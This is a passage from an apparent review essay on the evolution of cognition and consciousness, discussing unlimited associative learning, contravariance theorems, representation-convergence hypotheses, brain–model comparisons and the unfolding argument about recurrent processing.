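The third step, unlimited associative learning, is the center of their account. *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) defines it by five features. A bee looking for nectar, for example, can learn about a combination of stimuli, such as a color with a scent, even if the combination is new to it. It can also learn that a landmark predicts the flower, which in turn predicts nectar. It can connect two events with a gap between them, and it can quickly change its preference when the nectar runs out. "Unlimited" means there are far more possible associations than any animal could form in its lifetime.

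Birch and colleagues propose this kind of learning as a marker of consciousness because they think an animal needs a set of other capacities to learn this way, including attention and the ability to distinguish itself from the world. An animal without it might still be conscious.

They think that most vertebrates, some cephalopods and some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies, can learn in this way, while nematodes probably cannot. Both theories therefore place nematodes and flies on different steps. The two theories differ on goldfish and bees, which are on the same step if they share this kind of learning but on different steps if lamination is a separate transition.

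The evidence for the learning-based line is incomplete. Researchers have found several of the features in rats, pigeons, goldfish, honeybees and fruit flies, but in separate experiments. Birch and colleagues know of no direct test of whether an animal can combine them, for example by learning a chain of associations between complex patterns with gaps between them. In experiments with smells, researchers also can't easily be sure that the first smell has gone before the reward arrives.

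The theories also disagree about cause and effect. Barron and colleagues propose that more efficient wiring came first and new kinds of learning followed, whereas Ginsburg and Jablonka propose that the benefits of learning drove the change in wiring. Animals adjust to new challenges by trial and error, and their nervous systems change as they do so. If such adjustments help generation after generation, selection favors genes that make the useful wiring develop more reliably.

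This appears to face the dilemma about later benefits, since it explains a nervous system by the learning that the system makes possible. Saberi (2025), in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?*, replies that this depends on whether a primitive form of the new learning already existed. If it did, it could have helped animals at the time, and selection would not have had to depend on later benefits.

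Saberi concludes that the two accounts complement each other because they describe the same events at different levels. Wiring determines what an animal can learn, and how it uses that learning determines which wiring is efficient. This is convincing as a general picture, but the order still matters for any particular transition. If wiring came first, there should have been animals with many loops and no new kind of learning. If learning came first, some animals should have had a weak form of the new learning before the loops became common. The disagreement about goldfish and bees also suggests that the lists do not always include the same events.

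Other researchers question the list of steps. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, also starts from structure but adds a "transition zero", when cells began to coordinate a whole body without neurons, as they still do in sponges and placozoans (tiny flat animals). The first two architectures fit this account well because they correspond to the appearance of specialized cells and then of organs made from them, but recurrence, lamination and reflection fit it only loosely. Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, propose that even advanced abilities evolved through adjustments to mechanisms for learning and for grouping information into chunks.

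The experiment with 800 networks cannot show whether wiring or learning came first, because the researchers fixed the wiring before any learning began. Either could come first in a simulation where the wiring evolves over many generations, with a penalty for every connection and a reward for successful learning.

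## From trained networks to claims about all brains

Voudouris and colleagues trained 800 artificial networks to learn something about animals. Getting from networks to animals takes a further argument, which usually has this form:

1. A task is hard.
2. The networks that solve it share a property P, such as loops.
3. Brains solve the same task.
4. Therefore brains have P.

The first step fails if the task is easier than it looks. In the experiment with 800 networks, the fixed string length let feedforward networks do well on a grammar that should have been far too complex for them. P may be essential for the hard version of a task even if it doesn't help with the version the networks were given.

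The second step rests on a small sample, since researchers have tried only a few kinds of network. Even networks of one kind can differ inside. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, examined 30 gated recurrent networks that had all learned parity perfectly. They replaced the activity of some units with the activity produced by a different string, and checked whether the network's answer changed to fit that string. The number of units they had to replace to change the answer varied between networks. They did the same with attention heads in ten training runs of a language model that differed only in their random seed. On a simple task, they had to replace only one head in one run but five in another, although the two models were 99% and 97% accurate.

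The third step assumes that brains do the whole task. People lose track after a few levels of nesting, so they may not need whatever lets a network handle twenty levels.

Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth follows only if every possible solution has P, including those that nobody has built. A proof that P is necessary would establish this. Without one, the conclusion is a guess about unexplored solutions, and its reliability depends on how many there are.

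### One function, many mechanisms

Philosophers have debated a similar question since the 1960s. Multiple realizability is the thesis that systems with different physical makeups can have the same mental capacity. Hilary Putnam used it in 1967 to argue against the view that every kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. He pointed to the wide variety of creatures that seem able to feel pain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts. If an octopus and a person can both be in pain, and their brains have no relevant physical state in common, then pain cannot be identical to a state of the human brain.

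Polger and Shapiro (2016) doubt that multiple realization is as general in the cognitive sciences as most philosophers have assumed. In *Evidence and Modality*, they argue that philosophers also need evidence to claim that a capacity could have a different physical basis, even if no known creature has one. If nobody can find an actual case, they say, it should become harder to show that one is possible.

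The *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* describes an older objection, that different examples of a capacity may have something physical in common after all. For example, a crow's pallium and a monkey's cortex look like two different bases for the same ability if we compare how their neurons are arranged, in clusters in the crow and in layers in the monkey, but they look much more alike if we compare their connections. Anyone arguing that all brains must share a structure therefore first has to say how coarsely to describe it.

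Artificial networks provide actual cases of different structures giving the same answers. A recurrent network and its unrolled copy give the same answers for any fixed number of steps, though only the recurrent network has loops. For machines, this meets Polger and Shapiro's demand for evidence, but it doesn't show that evolution has ever produced both versions.

Fewer kinds of structure can probably support some functions than others. Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024), in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, summarize an argument by the philosopher Rosa Cao that complex, integrated functions constrain the physical structure more than functions that break down into simple, independent parts. An engineer can replace an independent part without changing the others, but the replacement for a part that interacts with many others has to reproduce all those interactions, and fewer things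 can do that.

### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

In 2024, Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins proposed a related idea, the contravariance principle. For a network of a given size, a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to resemble each other. If brains and artificial networks face the same hard task, they should therefore end up alike.

The size limit is essential because only it rules out most of the networks that can perform a task. Suppose a network has three on-off inputs and one on-off output. The inputs can occur in eight combinations, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules that assign an answer to every combination. A task that fixes the answer for one combination leaves 128 rules, one that fixes four leaves 16, and one that fixes all eight leaves a single rule. Endlessly many networks can still follow that rule, because a designer can always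 add units whose effects cancel out.

The principle also implies that a very simple task has many solutions unrelated to the brain's, so Cao and Yamins recommend comparing models with animals on complex, natural tasks. Touching four brackets in order is a poor choice by this standard, because an animal or model could do it with position memory, a few learned links or a stack.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the idea into theorems about two ways networks can match. Two layers are weakly aligned if every value in one is a weighted sum of the values in the other, plus a constant. Researchers usually look for this kind of match when they predict a neuron's activity from a network's units. Two layers are strongly aligned if each unit in one has its own counterpart in the other that responds the same way, apart from scale.

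For example, suppose two units in network A hold the values a and b, while two units in network B hold a + b and a − b. These layers are weakly but not strongly aligned. Both networks then apply a common nonlinear function that replaces negative values with zero:

| a, b | A afterwards | B before | B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
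| −1, −1 | 0, 0 | −2, 0 | 0, 0 |

In A, the first row is now the sum of the second and third. If B's values were still weighted sums of A's, the same would be true in B, but B's second and third rows add up to 0, 2, and its first row is 2, 0. The last row shows that adding a constant would not help, so the two networks no longer match even weakly.

The first theorem generalizes this. If two networks are weakly aligned in two successive layers, the units that the task really uses in the earlier layer must match one to one. The guaranteed share is

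AxisAlign ≥ m/d

where AxisAlign is the share of A's units in that layer with a counterpart in B, d is the number of units A has there, and m is the smallest number that any network of this design must use there to solve the task. If the layer has 100 units and the task requires 80, at least 80% of A's units have a counterpart. If the task requires only five, the theorem guarantees only 5%. The number m therefore works as a measure of how hard the task is.

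The second theorem concerns networks without redundant units. With rare exceptions, if two such networks are weakly aligned in the last layer compared, they are strongly aligned in all the earlier layers too. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering" because the alignment extends from the last layer back to the first.

Real networks never match perfectly, so the theorems also have approximate versions. In that of the second theorem, a mismatch in the last layer can grow by some factor with each step back. Suppose that factor is 2, each layer has 100 units, and a pair of units counts as matched at an accuracy of 0.9. If the final mismatch is 0.01, the formula still guarantees that about 90% of the units five layers back match. If it is 0.05, the formula guarantees no matches in that layer. Yamins and Nayebi have not yet calculated the actual factors for standard networks.

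### Can the theorems show that brains share an architecture?

From these results, Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and real brains is probably "mathematically inevitable", provided that certain conditions hold.

One condition is that brains and networks have few redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that evolution favors such brains because they save energy, but leave the measurement to future work. Trained networks often have redundant parts. For example, the LSTM that learned English had a second way to track grammatical number when the subject was next to its verb.

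The task must also be hard, meaning that m is close to d. Yamins and Nayebi argue that tasks often are this hard, because language models keep improving as they get larger and the added units must therefore be useful. The improvement shows that some of the added units help, but it doesn't show what share of a layer the task requires. Removing units until performance drops would give a better estimate.

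The most important condition here is that the two networks have comparable layers. The definition of m assumes a fixed general design, and the proofs compare one layer with the corresponding layer in the other network. Extensions cover networks of different depths and transformers, but they also need corresponding steps. Because the theorems assume similar architectures and conclude that the units behave similarly, they cannot show that brains must have a particular architecture.

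An unrolled network shows this limit clearly. Its units have exactly the same activity, step by step, as those of the recurrent original, so the two are as strongly aligned as networks can be, yet only the original has loops. Even a perfect neuron-by-neuron match between a model's activity and a brain's would therefore not establish that the two are wired the same way.

Yamins and Nayebi cite an experiment in which harder tasks made the activity of trained recurrent networks more alike but their connection weights more different. They explain that many different sets of weights can produce the same computation, for instance by using the units in a different order.

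### One best representation or many

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is bolder than contravariance because it covers systems trained on different tasks, not just systems that solve the same one. Networks trained only on images and networks trained only on text have partly similar internal activity. According to the hypothesis, this is because both are modeling the same world, and capable systems will move toward the same representation of it as they get more data and capacity.

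Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used "Umwelt" for the world as a particular kind of animal perceives it. A bee's Umwelt includes ultraviolet patterns on flowers but not the color red. Bosch and colleagues propose that a system's senses, body, goals, surroundings and energy supply determine what it represents, and that two systems have similar representations to the extent that these constraints overlap.

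Bosch and colleagues argue that many differences between systems are useful adaptations, whereas the hypothesis that there is one best representation implies that a system that differs from it is still imperfect. Mantis shrimps, for example, have sixteen types of photoreceptor, while people have three. Bogong moths use the stars as a compass and have visual neurons tuned to them. Sharper vision is not always better, because processing the whole visual field as finely as its center would require a brain about ten times as large. People also differ systematically from one another. For example, learning to read creates a specialized brain region.

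This evidence counts against the idea that brains have already converged. It bears less on the Platonic hypothesis, which concerns systems with ample data and capacity. Bosch and colleagues expect that a bee with a larger brain and more data would still not acquire human representations. That seems plausible, since it would still have a bee's eyes and needs, but nobody has tested it.

Their own hypothesis has the opposite weakness. It can attribute any similarity to overlapping constraints and any difference to constraints that don't overlap, so it is testable only if researchers specify the constraints first. Bosch and colleagues suggest doing this with models trained on very different data, such as smells or echoes. So far, most studies have used pictures people took of things they find interesting, sorted into categories named by people. Matches between such models and human brains may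 reveal little about the brains of other animals, such as bats.

Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, offer a third explanation. A system with limited resources has to compress what it learns, and when conditions keep changing, shortcuts take more space to store because each one needs a growing list of exceptions. Brains and networks would then converge on patterns that stay true across conditions. Dittrich and Kinne acknowledge that similar data, tasks and designs may be enough to explain the convergence, and propose an experiment that varies how much conditions change during training while keeping the data and design fixed.

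None of these explanations helps much with inferring architecture. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, the inference is even harder, because networks with very different wiring should all come to resemble the brain.

### When different models predict the brain equally well

To compare a language model with a brain, researchers give the same text to the model and to a person whose brain activity they record. They use part of the data to find the weighted sum of the model's units that best predicts the activity at each recording site, then test the prediction on the rest. *Lost in Translation* (Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues, 2024) reports that this works for transformers that predict the next word, transformers that fill in missing words, LSTMs and simple recurrent networks, and that researchers don't agree on which works best. Bosch and colleagues report the same for vision, where models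 with very different designs predict recordings about equally well.

A successful prediction favors one architecture only if the alternatives predict less well. If a model with loops and one without are equally accurate, the recordings give no reason to prefer either. They may still show that both models respond to something the brain also responds to, such as the meaning of a word. Tosato and colleagues point out that two systems can produce similar representations with different algorithms.

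Part of the problem is that a weighted sum of thousands of units is flexible enough to fit many things. Even untrained networks often predict brain activity well above chance, as Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge. But this flexibility doesn't fully explain the models' success. Models that perform better at their task also tend to predict the brain better, and early layers tend to match early brain areas while late layers match late ones. These patterns are evidence that the task shapes the representations, but they are weaker evidence about wiring, because models with several different architectures perform well.

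Which model best matches the brain can also depend on the measure. Another common method, representational similarity analysis, checks whether pictures or words that produce similar activity in the model also do so in the brain. Across a large set of models, scores from this method had a correlation of 0.73 with scores from weighted sums, so each explains only about half the variation in the other. Yamins and Nayebi attribute some of the disagreement to duplicate units. If ten units in a network do the same thing, the similarity analysis counts all ten, whereas a weighted sum can ignore nine of them.

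### The unfolding argument

According to some theories of consciousness, loops matter even if they make no difference to behavior. In recurrent processing theory, the first pass of signals through the visual areas is unconscious, and experience arises when higher areas send signals back. According to *Conscious birds*, a nervous system meets the theory's requirements if it has feedback connections along its sensory pathways and uses them during perception. Integrated information theory assigns each system a number, φ, for how much information the whole generates beyond its parts. Feedforward systems have a φ of zero, which implies that they are never conscious.

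Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, claim that such theories are either false or unscientific. They argue from four premises:

1. Science relies on physical measurements, which in this field depend on people's reports of what they experience.
2. For every recurrent system there is a feedforward system with the same inputs and outputs, and the reverse.
3. Unless an experiment looks inside, it cannot distinguish two such systems.
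4. Researchers cannot treat any kind of brain activity as a sign of consciousness from the outset, because they are trying to find out how the two are related.

Suppose surgeons replace the part of a woman's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones. She still says that the rain sounds like music. If she still hears consciously, a theory that says consciousness requires feedback loops is false. If the theory's supporters insist that she doesn't, no experiment on her reports could support their claim.

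Supporters of integrated information theory accept the second premise. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) states that an unconscious feedforward system could reproduce any behavior of a conscious one. In a small example with four noisy units, one version is recurrent, with a φ of 0.28 bits, and the other is a feedforward chain, with a φ of zero. For any input, both versions have the same probability of each output after two steps, so no number of such trials can distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit, however, gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right version after about 17 trials.

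The match holds only for a chosen number of steps, and a copy that could replace a brain for a lifetime would be enormous. *Time consciousness* also objects that the argument treats perception as an input at one moment and an output at a later one, and leaves out how a system changes in between.

Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, reply that the argument would rule out much of cognitive science. Different algorithms can also produce the same behavior. A program can add 7 to a number and subtract it again before continuing as usual, or a machine could look up every answer in a gigantic table. If behavior is the only evidence, nobody could support a theory about the algorithm behind it. One such theory explains consciousness by a "global workspace" that makes information available throughout the brain. Doerig and colleagues had defended it on the grounds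 that a feedforward network can have a workspace too. They later added that a lookup table would also have one if we define the workspace by its function. Usher and colleagues answer that looking something up and sharing information between processes are different algorithms.

They also reject the fourth premise. Researchers could briefly disrupt feedback in a volunteer's brain with magnetic pulses and ask whether the experience changed. The result could be evidence for or against recurrent processing theory, and researchers could interpret it without assuming the theory.

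In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) answered an earlier appeal to experience. They say science can study experience only through reports, brain activity and the relationship between them, and that none of these data can test integrated information theory as a theory of consciousness.

The magnetic pulses would test whether people's own feedback connections matter to what they experience. But Doerig and colleagues are right on the narrower point that the pulses could not show whether the loops themselves matter or only the function they perform. Disrupting the feedback stops both at once, and an implant that performed the same function without loops would leave the volunteer's reports unchanged.

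Supporters of recurrent processing theory could avoid the dilemma by giving up the claim about wiring. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that one can read the theory as a claim about an algorithm or about physical causes. If it is about an algorithm, an unrolled copy could be conscious too, because it carries out the same steps in the same order.

*Falsification and consciousness* (2020) extends the problem to most current theories of consciousness. If a theory predicts experience from a system's internal workings, and those can change while the system's reports stay the same, one can always substitute a system whose reports disagree with the prediction. If the theory instead ties its predictions to the reports, the two can never disagree, so no result could count against the theory.

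The consequences are less serious for abilities such as matching brackets. Behavior alone cannot show that an animal uses loops, but researchers can look for them in its brain, and such evidence is uncontroversial.

### What makes the inference stronger

Doerig and colleagues, like Klein, think brains have loops because loops save neurons and a brain must fit inside a skull, though they mention image recognition as an exception. A limit on size therefore rules out many alternatives that are possible in principle. If every network small enough to fit in a bee's head needed loops to navigate home, we would have good reason to expect loops in bees' brains, even without a general proof.

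Time limits exclude other solutions. If each stage of processing takes 10 milliseconds and a monkey has to recognize an object within 200 milliseconds, at most 20 stages can run in sequence, whether they use separate areas or reuse the same ones. Noise rules out networks that store a whole stack in the digits of one number.

Whittington and Dorrell explain how energy can affect what single neurons do. Suppose two neurons must carry two independent values, each between −1 and 1. Firing rates cannot be negative, so each neuron needs a baseline high enough to offset its lowest value. If each neuron carries one value, both need a baseline of 1, or 2 in total. If they instead carry the sum and the difference, scaled so that the signals vary as much as before, each needs a baseline of about 1.41, or 2.83 in total. Keeping the values separate therefore takes less energy, at least if both can be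 extreme at the same time. The same reasoning applies to any brain with these limits, whatever its shape. Whittington and Dorrell suspect that cortical layers affect how a brain carries out an algorithm but not which algorithm it uses, which would fit the success of the crows.

Such arguments show which solutions need few resources, but evolution doesn't always find the one that needs the fewest. Researchers also need to check how a given brain works, and they learn more by interfering with it than by watching it. Tosato and colleagues propose damaging or stimulating brains and language models in similar ways and comparing the effects. The comparison is most useful when the effects are selective, as when removing one unit from the English LSTM disrupted agreement mainly across an intervening noun. A similar pattern after disrupting a brain would be much harder to explain as coincidence than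 a general decline would.

He and colleagues calculated how much evidence a claim about a mechanism requires. The average number of trials is at least

ln(1/α) / D*

where α is the accepted risk of wrongly confirming the claim, and D* is the average evidence per trial against the most similar mechanism for which the claim is false. With a 5% risk and a D* of 0.01, that makes about 300 trials. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. This can happen even when researchers record from inside a system. In four-unit networks with one unit left unrecorded, mechanisms whose φ differed by up to 1.13 bits produced identical data. In a network with two hidden units, setting one of them a single time separated mechanisms that recordings of any length could not. Neuroscientists record only a tiny fraction of an animal's neurons, so they face this problem all the time.

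The same structure evolving more than once is another kind of evidence. Photoreceptor systems evolved several times independently, which Bosch and colleagues attribute to constraints that overlap at a deeper level. Each independent origin is like a new run of the same experiment. If half of all workable designs for some ability had loops, the chance that five separate lineages would all end up with loops by luck would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. But if the five inherited their loops from a common ancestor, they count as one case. Even nematodes have some feedback connections, so finding loops in many animals is weak evidence that any particular ability requires them.

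Crows and monkeys would be good subjects for combining these approaches. Researchers could disrupt the crow's nidopallium caudolaterale and the monkey's prefrontal cortex while the animals produce nested sequences, and compare the errors. If both species lost track of which pair they had opened last but still remembered which brackets belong together, they probably use similar methods. Tests on other birds and mammals could then help show whether the two lineages inherited the method or evolved it separately.
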